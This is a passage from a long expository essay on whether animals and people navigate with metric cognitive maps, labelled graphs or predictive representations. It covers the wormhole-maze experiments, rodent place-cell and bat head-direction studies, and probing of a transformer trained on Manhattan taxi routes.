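Gallistel (1990) compared the geometries a spatial map could have and concluded that animals must have Euclidean maps. An animal can take a detour knowing only which paths connect, so detours alone don't establish this. An animal that reliably takes the shorter of two detours must know something about their lengths, but it may not know which way the goal lies. People do seem to know about lengths. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) found that people chose the route that was shortest in metres over longer routes with the same number of connections.

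### The case for a map and the case for a graph

*Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* (Gallistel and Cramer, 1996) explains how an animal could build a metric map. Dead reckoning gives the animal's position relative to home, and its senses give a landmark's position relative to its body. Adding the two gives the landmark's position on the map. If our bee is at (200, 100), flying east, and sees a tree 50 m to its left, the tree is at (200, 150). This one sighting lets the bee work out the course to the tree from the hive, either feeder, or anywhere else on its map.

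A metric map also allows a better estimate of one distance to improve the others, because all the distances have to fit together. Baumann and Mallot (2023) point out in *Metric information in cognitive maps* that in a labelled graph, a better estimate of one path leaves the others unchanged.

A labelled graph has the advantage that its distances and angles need not be consistent with each other. Suppose the bee remembers that A is 300 m from the hive, B is 400 m from it, and the two directions are at right angles, but mistakenly remembers 420 m between A and B. No flat map can include all four values, because the other three put A and B 500 m apart. To make a metric map, the bee would have to change at least one value. With a labelled graph, it could keep them all and still choose short routes, or estimate a shortcut by adding vectors along a known path. A graph also records which paths exist,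 whereas the coordinates of two places do not show that there is a lake between them.

Warren's review finds that people's spatial judgements are often poor and inconsistent. When people point to places they know but cannot see, their average error ranges from 20° to 100° across studies. They remember junctions as closer to right angles than they are. They also judge the distance from a landmark to an ordinary place as shorter than the distance back, although the two must be equal on a metric map. But a person could have a consistent map and still make biased judgements when using it. Warren complains that it is unclear what evidence could refute the metric-map hypothesis, because nobody has said how much error it allows.

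Ants may show a similar asymmetry. *Computation and cognitive maps* describes ants whose navigation lacks the symmetry a metric map requires and argues that a graph explains it better. An ant with separate memories for its outward and homeward journeys could also behave asymmetrically, even if no graph linked those memories.

In ordinary surroundings, practice makes a metric map and a graph harder to tell apart. Muryy and Glennerster (2021) note in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* that a graph's distances and angles could become so accurate that someone using it would point as well as someone using a map. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs surroundings that no accurate map can represent.

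### A maze with wormholes

Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, built such a place in virtual reality. People wearing headsets walked through a hedge maze 11 m across. Straight corridors led from a home base to eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase, which people could see only one at a time. Nineteen people learned an ordinary maze, and 20 learned a version with two wormholes. When someone entered a wormhole, the computer instantly turned the maze by 90° around them and moved them to a corridor 6 or 10 m away. The views at the two ends matched, so nothing seemed to jump.

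No flat map can represent this maze accurately. Someone who walked from the cactus to home, on to the bookcase and then through a wormhole would arrive back at the cactus, but 6 m from where they started in the real room.

People first explored the maze for eight minutes, then practised walking from home to each object. The direct corridors contained no wormholes, so both groups had the information they needed to learn where each object was relative to home. The wormhole maze was about as easy to learn as the ordinary one. (Another 13 people, seven of them in the wormhole maze, never learned it well enough to take part in the tests.)

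In the main test, people walked to one object, and then the maze disappeared, leaving bare ground. They had to walk straight to where they thought another object was. If they had an accurate metric map, the wormholes should not have affected their direction. If they were adding up the lengths and angles of the shortest path they knew, which led through a wormhole, they should have been 45° off in a predictable direction. If they knew only which places were connected, they should have had no consistent direction.

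People who had learned the ordinary maze were off by 4° on average, and those who had learned the wormhole maze by 37°. The wormhole group's errors also went in the predicted direction when they walked between the same two objects in reverse. On a metric map, the courses from cactus to bookcase and from bookcase to cactus must be exactly opposite. The wormhole group's courses were 75° from opposite, compared with 9° for the ordinary maze group.

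A second experiment, with 11 people, tested whether wormholes could change the apparent order of neighbouring objects. From the same starting point, each person walked towards an object near a wormhole exit and towards its neighbours on either side. In 66% of cases, people walked as if the middle object were on the far side of one of its neighbours. Only one person in this experiment, and nobody in the first, reported noticing anything odd about the space.

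These results are strong evidence against an accurate metric map and against a network of bare connections. Warren and colleagues calculated that the shortcut data were more than 100 times as probable under the labelled graph as under an accurate map. The calculation did not cover a distorted map, but they argued that such a map would have to give the cactus a single position, probably a compromise between the two places where people had found it. Shortcuts should then have been off by about 50% of 45°, but they were off by 83% and 94% of that angle in the two experiments.

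### One distorted map, or several small ones

Baumann and Mallot tested whether a distorted map could produce the errors in Warren and colleagues' data. They described the maze as a graph, with a point at every corner and the lengths and angles that a walker would experience, including those through the wormholes. They then used a computer to place the points on a flat surface so that the distances and angles matched the graph as closely as possible. This method can move every corner of the maze, rather than only finding a compromise between two positions for one object.

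The distorted map predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. In the first experiment, the graph's predictions were off by an average of 12° and the map's by 15°. In the second, they were off by 6° and 2°. Neither difference was significant, but with only 10 and 11 people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Errors to the left also counted as negative and errors to the right as positive, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages.

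Baumann and Mallot prefer the map partly because it is simpler. They compared the two models using a score that penalises free parameters, of which the graph has 162 and the map 82. The map scored better by about 184 points in the first experiment. With ten people, the penalty for 80 extra parameters is 80 × ln 10 ≈ 184, which accounts for the whole difference. But nobody had adjusted these parameters to fit people's shortcuts, since the graph's values came from the maze and the map's coordinates came from the graph. The comparison shows that coordinates are a more compact way to store the layout, but it gives little reason to think people store it that way.

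The map also had an unfair advantage because Baumann and Mallot chose it from two possible maps the computer found. They kept the one that better predicted people's shortcuts, even though the other matched the graph's distances and angles more closely. Some corridors cross on the map they kept. When Warren and colleagues asked people to sketch the maze, nobody drew crossing corridors, although people may have tidied up their drawings.

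Baumann and Mallot have still shown that the wormhole results do not rule out every metric map. A better test would check whether people use a new measurement of one part of the maze to correct their estimates of other parts. After people had learned the maze, the experimenter could lengthen one corridor, let them walk only that corridor again, and then test shortcuts between places whose usual route does not include it. If people have a metric map, other places on it would have to shift to make room for the longer corridor, so some of these shortcuts should change. If they have a labelled graph, the shortcuts should stay the same.

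People might also have several small maps instead of one large one. In 2008 the psychologist Tobias Meilinger proposed that people represent each area they can see at once in its own frame of reference, and remember how to get from one frame to the next. Warren and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Meilinger and others in which people remembered objects in a single frame if they had seen them all together, but not if they had walked from one to another.

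*Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020) compared two models of how people point in a maze with wormholes. One was a single distorted map, and the other also allowed each region to rotate independently. The model with rotating regions fitted best, which suggests that people did not remember the regions in a consistent orientation relative to one another. However, adding rotations to a model can hardly worsen its fit, so the result is convincing only if the comparison accounted for the added flexibility.

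Peer, Brunec and colleagues (2021) propose in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* that the same person can have both a metric map and a graph, and use one or the other depending on the surroundings and the task. They accept that people can form non-Euclidean representations, but they are cautious about drawing conclusions from the fact that hardly anyone notices the wormholes, because people expect a place to make sense and may blame their confusion on a lapse of attention or a poor sense of direction.

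Peer and colleagues leave open which format comes first. People might learn separate routes and later combine them into a map, or build a map by dead reckoning and later memorise the most useful paths. They support the second possibility with the case of a former London taxi driver with damage to the hippocampus. He could still find his way along the main roads of a virtual London but tended to get lost when a route involved more side streets. He may have lost his map and kept a graph of the main roads, or he may have had a graph all along and lost its less-used parts.

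If people can use either format, almost any result is compatible with the proposal. To test it, researchers would have to predict when people will use each one. For example, they might predict that people use a metric map for a town square they can see all at once and a graph for the streets that lead away from it.

### Storing predictions instead of positions

An animal could also plan routes from a record of where it tends to go next. In the successor representation, a method from machine learning, the animal stores, for each place, how often it expects to visit every other place, with later visits given less weight. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains that the stored value for a place is higher if the animal is more likely to reach it and likely to do so sooner.

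Let T be a table of the chances of moving from each place to each other place in one step, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later visits. The table of expected visits is then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹.

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the animal's present position as one visit. To find how good it is to be in each place, the animal multiplies M by R, a list of the reward available at each place:

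V = MR.

Suppose a rat moves among three places in a row: left, middle and right. From either end it always moves to the middle, and from the middle it goes left or right equally often. The first number in each cell below is the expected number of visits with γ = 0.5. The second is what that number should become if an experimenter puts a barrier between the middle and the right, so that a rat on the right has to stay there.

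| Starting from | Visits to left | Visits to middle | Visits to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.17 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.17 → 0 |
| Middle | 0.33 → 0.67 | 1.33 → 1.33 | 0.33 → 0 |
| Right | 0.17 → 0 | 0.67 → 0 | 1.17 → 2.00 |

Before the barrier, with food worth 1 on the right, the values of the three places are 0.17, 0.33 and 1.17, as in the last column. They rise towards the right, so the rat goes right. If the food moves to the left, the rat has to discover this, but then it only needs to change R. The values become those in the first column, 1.17, 0.33 and 0.17, and the rat goes left without relearning anything about the places.

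The barrier is harder for the rat to deal with, because closing one connection changes seven of the nine numbers in M. Until the rat relearns them, it may still head towards food it cannot reach. In the simplest version, it corrects its predictions from a place only when it leaves that place. After running into the barrier, it starts to correct its predictions from the middle, but those from the left stay wrong until it walks from left to middle again. A rat that stored each connection separately and planned its route afresh would have to delete only one connection.

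The successor representation is a kind of cognitive map, since an animal can use it to plan a path to any place it has learned to reach. But it does not provide shortcuts across ground the animal has never crossed. If our bee had flown only between the hive and each feeder, it would expect to reach B from A by way of the hive, and would fly 700 m instead of 500 m. Its predictions would also depend on its habits. If it usually went to A, it would expect more visits to A than to B, even if both were equally far from the hive.

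### Rats, people and algorithms in a changing maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested whether rats and people adapt to barriers in the way this method predicts. Nine rats ran on a raised platform 2 m square, made of 100 removable tiles, and 18 people moved around a virtual copy. Fog on the virtual floor meant that people could see only the tiles next to them. The goal was invisible but always in the same position relative to a black curtain on one side. Once the rats and people had learned to find it, the researchers removed tiles to block the direct way. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials in each, and gave the rats and people 45 seconds per trial.

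The researchers compared the paths with those of three learning algorithms. A model-free algorithm stores how well each move from each tile has worked out, but not how the tiles connect. A model-based algorithm records which tiles are present and searches for the shortest path. The third uses the successor representation.

To compare the algorithms, de Cothi and colleagues made each one follow the path that a rat or person had taken and calculated the probability it assigned to each step. The successor algorithm was the best fit for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free algorithm was the worst fit overall.

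They then trained the algorithms on each individual's paths through the earlier layouts and let them navigate on their own. The model-based algorithm reached the goal most often and was closest to people in overall success. People's paths were mostly closer to the successor algorithm's, except in the first five trials in a new layout, when they were closer to the model-based algorithm's. People may have planned at first and then relied on stored predictions, although the routes also became longer and more complicated in later trials.

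If the researchers had recorded only how often people reached the goal, they might have concluded that people plan like the model-based algorithm. A whole path includes dozens of decisions, whereas each rat in the sunburst maze made only one choice. Wrong turns are especially useful for telling the algorithms apart because the algorithms make different mistakes. Researchers have since used detours in a similar way to test a neural network trained on taxi routes.

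The successor algorithm consistently fit the data better than the model-based one, but the difference may have been small on any one trial. For people, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio was 538. If this covers all 4,500 human trials, a typical trial was about 13% more probable under the successor algorithm.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether rats and people have metric maps. The researchers gave every algorithm its current tile, so none had to work out its position. On a grid of equal tiles, knowing which tiles connect is also enough to work out distances.

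De Cothi and colleagues also left out a simpler competing model. A rat could remember where the goal is relative to the curtain, head straight for the goal, and follow the edge of any gap it met until the way was clear. This rat would make many of the same early mistakes as the successor algorithm, which also starts by heading for the goal as if the floor were complete. Adding a competing model can matter a lot. The labelled graph explained the wormhole data much better than its competition until Baumann and Mallot added a distorted map.

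## What recordings and stimulation of the brain add

Very different models can predict the same paths, as the labelled graph and the distorted map did in the wormhole maze. Recording an animal's neurons can help show what an internal state encodes, but not whether the animal uses that state to decide where to go. To test that, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the animal's behaviour changes as the state's supposed content predicts.

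### Place cells, grid cells and head-direction cells

Experimenters find place cells by recording from a rat's hippocampus while the rat forages in an enclosure. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in one part of the floor, called the cell's place field. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire in many patches of the floor. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes these patches as a periodic hexagonal lattice.

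Because the pattern repeats, the firing of one grid cell does not reveal which patch the rat is in. Combining cells with different spacings could resolve this. For example, on a track 120 cm long, one group of cells might repeat its pattern every 30 cm and another every 40 cm. If the 30 cm group indicates that the rat is 10 cm into a cycle, the rat could be at 10, 40, 70 or 100 cm. If the 40 cm group indicates that it is 30 cm into a cycle, it could be at 30, 70 or 110 cm, so only 70 cm fits both.

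Pezzulo and colleagues call this lattice a coordinate system, which a metric map needs. They also explain that the animal's own movement updates the grid activity, so the same cells could serve an animal that only does dead reckoning.

Head-direction cells fire most when an animal faces a particular direction, regardless of its location. Ranck discovered them in rats in the 1980s, according to *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space*. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* reports similar activity in people.

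Pezzulo and colleagues add that grid-cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience navigating. O'Keefe and Nadel's claim that the framework is innate needs evidence of this kind.

Names such as "place cell" may be too narrow, however. In another experiment that Pezzulo and colleagues describe, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch, then released the lever at a target pitch. Some hippocampal and entorhinal neurons that fire at particular places also fired at particular pitches. Place cells may therefore mark a rat's progress through whatever it is keeping track of, such as location or pitch.

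### Why decoding is not enough

An experimenter who records enough of these cells can train a decoder, a statistical model that estimates the animal's position or heading from their activity. But an experimenter can also decode position from activity that does not guide the animal's behavior. Suppose a rat's heart beats faster the closer the rat gets to food at the end of a track. An experimenter could estimate the rat's position from its pulse, but the pulse would fail Shea's condition because the rat would not be using it to find the food.

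Failing to decode something from brain recordings is also weak evidence that the animal doesn't know it. In the experiment with four connected boxes, the rats knew which doors were open, even though their place cells did not respond when this changed.

Experimenters can test whether an animal needs some brain activity by disrupting it. When a rat sleeps or rests, its hippocampus produces short bursts of fast activity called ripples. During ripples, place cells often repeat firing sequences from an earlier run, according to *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* found that rats learned navigation tasks less well when ripples were disrupted. The rats evidently needed this activity, but disrupting it might have impaired their learning just as much if it carried something other than a record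 of places.

### Making mice lick in the wrong place

An awake animal's place cells usually fire when it is in their place fields, so it is hard to tell whether the cells or the surroundings are guiding it. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) separated the two by making place cells fire when the animal was outside their place fields.

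Each mouse, with its head held still, ran on a wheel to move along a virtual track 2 m long. To earn sugar water, the mouse had to stay for three seconds in a reward zone between 160 and 179 cm and lick at least three times. The trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall. The trained mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

The researchers modified neurons in the hippocampus to glow when active and to fire when a laser hit them. They recorded about 600 neurons in each session and found place fields in about 140. They then chose one group of neurons and stimulated it for a second each time the mouse passed the 105 cm mark.

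| Cells stimulated at 105 cm | Sessions | Licking near that point | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place cells for the reward zone | 12 | Increased (p = 0.0098) | Decreased (p = 0.016) |
| Place cells for the start of the track | 9 | No increase (p = 1) | Increased (p = 0.031) |
| Cells without a place field | 10 | No increase (p = 0.49) | No clear change (p = 0.38) |
| None | 12 | No increase (p = 0.84) | No clear change (p = 0.25) |

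Stimulating the reward-zone cells made mice lick more at a point they usually ran past. Only about 15 of the targeted cells responded in an average session, and licking increased more when more cells responded (R² = 0.34). A general rise in brain activity is an unlikely explanation, because stimulating cells without a place field activated more neurons but did not increase licking there.

The mice that ran too far may have been relying partly on dead reckoning. Robinson and colleagues suggest that stimulating the start-zone cells set the mice's estimate of how far they had run back to an earlier point on the track, and that what the mice saw did not fully correct it. After a complete reset, a mouse at 105 cm would have placed itself at about 35 cm and tried to run another 134 cm to the reward, well past the end wall. Robinson and colleagues propose using a longer track. If their explanation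 is right and the reset is complete, mice should overshoot there by about 70 cm, the distance between the stimulated cells' place fields and the point of stimulation.

The stimulation also suppressed some untargeted place cells, and afterwards many place fields had moved, with more of them near the middle of the track. After sessions with reward-zone stimulation, the mice licked less in the real reward zone. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that one or two of the cells they activated may have encoded the reward itself.

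Despite these complications, the result is good evidence that place-cell activity can affect what a mouse does. It is not much evidence for a map, because a straight track has only one route. A link between the cells for one place and the action the mouse had learned to perform there would be enough to explain the extra licking.

### Rewarding a place during sleep

Place cells also fire while an animal sleeps away from the places they represent. In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* (2015), de Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues used this activity to motivate mice to visit a place without taking them there.

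The researchers implanted an electrode in each mouse's medial forebrain bundle, a tract whose stimulation mice find rewarding. As the mouse explored an arena, they looked for one place cell that they could clearly distinguish from its neighbours. The mouse then slept for an hour in its home cage. Whenever a computer detected that cell firing, it stimulated the bundle within 2 ms. This happened on average 567 times in slow-wave sleep and 11 times in REM sleep. More than a third of the stimulations in slow-wave sleep came during ripples, although ripples took up only 1.4% of the time asleep.

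After waking, the mice spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field as they had before, and they reached it sooner. The researchers carried the mice to a different starting point at the edge of the arena for each one-minute trial, always outside the place field. The first starting point was on the side opposite the field.

Only five mice completed this procedure, and the researchers knew which treatment each had received. All five changed in the predicted direction, which gives p = 0.043 in the researchers' test. An exact calculation gives 0.0625, because five mice would all change in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Two other mice, in which the stimulation turned out not to be rewarding, developed no preference for the place field. They are a suitable control, but two mice are very few.

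Robinson and colleagues object that the electrode probably rewarded other brain activity that accompanied the chosen cell's firing. If so, the experiment shows that a pattern of brain activity during sleep carries information about a place, but not what the chosen cell contributes. They avoided this in their own experiment by choosing which cells to activate.

The sleep experiment is nevertheless the better evidence for a map. The mice did not practise a route while they slept, and no single movement would have brought them to the place field from all the starting points. They must have combined a new goal with something they already knew about the arena. But that knowledge may have been only a memory of the view from the place field. If the cell's firing reactivated this memory, a mouse could have found the spot by matching the remembered view to the cues it could see around the arena.

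Neither experiment tested whether mice relate several places to one another. Researchers could try to test this in a small arena laid out like our bee's landscape, with a nest in place of the hive. While a mouse stands at R, an experimenter would activate its cells for A. If this activity serves as the mouse's position on a metric map, the mouse should head due west for the nest, although the correct course from R is 22° south of west. If it wants to go to B, it should head 37° west of north instead of 68°. A link between A and one action would not produce both errors. The mouse must never have travelled from A to B, or it might repeat a course it had learned.

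### A compass on an island

Most recordings of spatial neurons come from small rooms, where a few cues dominate. In a familiar room, a cue card on the wall sets the orientation of rodents' head-direction cells, according to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, and when an experimenter moves the card, the cells' preferred directions shift with it. Outdoors, this could make the cells a poor compass, because different landmarks might set their orientation differently in different places, and the moon might shift it as it moves across the sky.

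Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, tested this on Latham Island, an uninhabited island off Tanzania about 350 m long and 250 m wide. They took six wild Egyptian fruit bats there and released them one at a time at night. Each bat carried a device that recorded individual neurons and tracked the bat's position by GPS. Of the 406 neurons recorded, 97 were head-direction cells.

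The bats could see only part of the island at once, but the cells kept much the same preferred directions across it. The west and south shores run at about 90° to each other, so if the cells were aligned with the nearest shore, their preferred directions should turn by about 90° between the two. The median difference was less than 30°. The cells also kept their directions when the moon was below the horizon or hidden by cloud, although only 20 cells from four bats provided enough data for this comparison.

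The compass took several nights to stabilize. Some cells recorded on the first nights changed their preferred direction considerably within ten minutes, one by 123°, while cells recorded on later nights changed very little. The researchers moved the electrodes every day, so these were different cells. Palgi and colleagues think the bats gradually learned the island's landmarks and shape, and they report ruling out a magnetic origin for the signal.

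A decoder could estimate a bat's heading from recordings of its neurons with a median error of 30°, compared with 90° for guessing. The bats' own sense of direction may be much better, because the decoder used only a small sample of their neurons.

A stable compass makes a metric map of the island more plausible, because places can share a coordinate frame only if the reference direction is the same everywhere. If it had differed between parts of the island, the bats' knowledge might have resembled the collection of small maps that Meilinger proposed for people. But a bat that relied on dead reckoning or stored vectors would also need a stable compass, so this finding does not favour a map over those strategies.

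Palgi and colleagues found a compass in the bats' brains, and they propose that landmarks align it. Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Build a Sense of Direction* (2026) went further, calling the study part of the "first-ever wild experiments in mammalian mapmaking" and reporting that landmarks had informed the bats' mental map. Palgi and colleagues recorded the cells without changing their activity, so they did not test whether the bats used them to steer. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Neuroscience in the Wild*, the laboratory is also recording place cells on the island, but the findings listed in that source so far are about direction.

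Activating a few place cells can change where a mouse stops and licks, so it is hard to argue that navigation in mammals needs no internal record of places. The neural evidence is much less useful for determining which kind of map they have. An animal with a labelled graph or a set of stored predictions also needs to register which place it is in, and place cells could signal this. The grid-cell lattice fits most naturally with a metric map, but researchers would still have to show that animals use it to compute courses between places.

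### What insect brains leave open

The insect brain has a compass too. When Palgi and colleagues plotted the combined activity of the bats' head-direction cells, the points formed a ring, which they compare with findings in rodents and flies. The insect central complex also has a plausible circuit for dead reckoning. But neither the compass nor the circuit helps to decide between Wehner and Menzel, because both of their accounts allow for compasses and dead reckoning in insects.

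Cells that fired at particular places in a bee's foraging area would be more relevant, but they would not settle the dispute either. A bee that matches views needs neurons that respond to familiar scenes. Because the bee sees each scene from a particular place, these neurons could look like place cells to a researcher who compared their firing only with the bee's position. To distinguish them from place cells, the researcher would have to change the scene without moving the bee, or bring the bee to the same place facing another way.

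Such recordings would be difficult to make in flying bees, because no bee could lift the device that the bats carried. Bumblebees that walk in a small arena, like those that learned two home vectors, might be more practical subjects. If they have place-like cells, researchers could activate the cells for one feeder while a bee stood at another, and see which way it walked.

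## Testing a network trained on taxi routes

Researchers can read and change the internal state of an artificial neural network, which nobody can yet do with the brain of a flying bee. One such network learned to give directions through Manhattan. In 2024 a team concluded from its routes that it had not learned the street map, but in September 2026 a second team examined its internal state and concluded that it had.

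The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text in a chatbot and intersections and turns here, and gives a probability for each possible next token. For every token it has read, it holds a list of numbers, called internal activations, which it updates in a series of layers before making a prediction. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to condense them into a summary. Unlike a desert ant, which keeps a running total instead of a record of its whole walk, a transformer keeps the whole route, so it might predict turns without ever computing the taxi's location.

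### Learning Manhattan from turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride used to train the networks listed an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as north or south-west, and an end marker. The training data contained no map or coordinates.

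The researchers trained a separate network on each of three kinds of ride. Some rides took the shortest path between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips. Others took the shortest path after the researchers added imaginary traffic. The rest were random walks through the streets, and the researchers used the intersection where each walk ended as its destination. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters and learned from 91 million rides.

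All three networks did well on ordinary rides. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen together in training. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's activations, to identify the taxi's current intersection. The probe was right more than 90% of the time for every network and 99% of the time for the network trained on random walks.

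But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

### Detours and continuations

In the detour test, the network chose each turn, but the researchers replaced its choice with another legal turn with a fixed probability. They always left a way to reach the destination within the 100 moves allowed. In the harder version, the replacement was the legal turn the network had rated least likely.

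In the compression test, two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, so any directions that are valid for one are valid for the other. The researchers had the network generate 30 continuations after one route, then checked whether it gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair failed if any token fell below 1%.

| Training rides | Valid routes without detours | Half the turns replaced | Three quarters replaced | Pairs passing the compression test |
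|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Random walks | 99% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The networks trained on shortest paths failed much more often when a few of their turns were replaced. Replacing 1% of turns cut the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%. The random-walk network was affected much less, perhaps because its training rides included many unnecessary turns.

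The random-walk network's score of 50% on the compression test is also less bad than it looks. If the continuations were independent of one another, a network that accepted 97.7% of them would pass only half the pairs. The score rose to 79% when Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%. They say their conclusion holds at every threshold, but failing a fifth of the pairs is much less serious than failing half.

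A network could pass the compression test by treating all places alike. A distinction test checked for this with routes that end at different places and so have different valid continuations. The random-walk network scored 99% or more on both parts of this test. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several tokens at once raised its compression score on the shortest-path rides but slightly lowered its precision on the distinction test.

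### A map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network generate 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections. Whenever a route included an impossible turn, a program added the street that let the route continue for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that left the intersection heading east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

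To see whether occasional mistakes could produce such a map, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction in 20% of them, the share of the network's own routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

The control rules out random errors in writing down a good route, but not a network that has a good map and loses track of its position. In the control, the route still continues from the right corner after an error, so the program can repair it by joining two corners that really are neighbours. A network that had lost track of its position would continue the route from some other corner, and the program might have to draw a street across several blocks to reach it.

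### Moving the taxi from inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many rides that passed through it and subtracted the average for all intersections. They call the result the intersection's feature. For 99.6% of intersections, the feature that best matched the network's activations was the correct one on at least 90% of visits.

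This adds little to the earlier probe, which had already found the taxi's position. To test whether the network used the features, Beckmann and colleagues made what they call a teleportation edit. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but the taxi had to turn a different way at each to reach it. When the taxi was at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's feature from the activations and added the other's.

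If the network uses the feature as the taxi's position, it should choose the turn that would be right at the other intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the features of random intersections. In a larger set of trials covering 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.

This resembles the experiment proposed earlier, in which we would activate a mouse's cells for A while the mouse stands at R. The result is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the taxi's position. But the destination was always one move away, so the trials did not require knowledge of any longer path.

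The researchers also tested in two ways whether the network represents streets. First, they added an intersection's feature, fed the network a legal turn, and measured which intersection's feature grew most. Out of more than 4,500 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to read the next intersection from the network's activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

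The first of these street tests has given odd results in other networks. In a smaller random-walk network that navigated better, the correct intersection was in the top five for only 39.7% of streets. As another network of that size trained, its score on this test fell by almost half while its probe score and navigation improved. Beckmann and colleagues therefore count success on the test as evidence of stored streets but do not count failure as evidence against them. They may be right, since the test is artificial and gives the network only one earlier position to look back on. But this also means that the test could hardly have counted against their claim.

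### Finding the way to the goal

The network's position record works somewhat like dead reckoning. On rides of about 30 moves, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's intersection 99.8% of the time. When they removed the position information from the activations for earlier moves, accuracy fell to 14.8%. Removing the average activation for each earlier turn had little effect. The network evidently updates its recent positions rather than adding up all the turns again from the start.

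A separate signal encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues call it the goal compass, although an animal's compass gives the direction of north rather than of a goal. They could read this direction from the signal with a median error of 18°. When they set the signal to a direction of their choice, the taxi travelled that way over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18°.

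They also removed the signal. On rides that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination, the share of taxis that got there fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns were still legal. Removing an equally large random part of the activations made almost no difference. The network therefore uses different information to choose legal turns than to head for the destination.

A map that only lists connections is enough for making legal turns, but not for finding the direction of a destination many blocks away. The goal compass gives that direction, at least roughly, but a metric map would also have to give distances. Beckmann and colleagues also estimated the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately from their features (R² = 0.988), but they did not test whether the network uses these coordinates. The same method worked moderately well on an untrained network (R² of about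 0.5), which had learned nothing about Manhattan.

### How the network loses its place

The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among their features fits into only 244 dimensions. The features therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition, so activations that match one intersection partly match others too. The average angle between a feature and the feature closest to it is 48°, so a signal for the true intersection also activates that closest feature about 67% as strongly.

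Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, close to the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals. The overlap gives its closest neighbour a signal of 335, so other activity would have to add 165 to make the neighbour the better match. If the true signal drops to 170, as it does in some of the worst failures, the neighbour's signal is 114 and the gap is only 56. Noise often closes a gap that small, since its typical size is around 50 to 90. Even for an intersection whose feature doesn't overlap at all, the gap is now only 170. Noise that large is unlikely at any one intersection, but it is more likely to occur at one of the thousands in the network.

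Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the true one. The network can then recover by drawing on its earlier positions.

The mix-ups become dangerous when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, because the position signal then weakens sharply and the noise is high. Training hardly prepares the network for this, since only 0.1% of positions in rides like those used for training came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go.

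The rides Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map reach this situation much more often, because their random origins and destinations are typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides of this kind, which they call stress rides, and 8.5% included an illegal turn. (Vafa and colleagues' figure of 20% probably also includes rides that ended in the wrong place.) Only 5.4% of positions were deep into a ride and far from the goal, but 57% of the rides with an illegal turn went wrong at such a position. Across all the stress rides, the researchers could still read the taxi's intersection 99% of the time.

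Detours cause the same problem. A single forced turn does not disturb the position signal more than a turn the network chooses. But each detour forces the least likely legal turn, which nearly always points away from the destination, so repeated detours keep the taxi far away while it uses up its moves. When three quarters of its turns could be replaced, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%.

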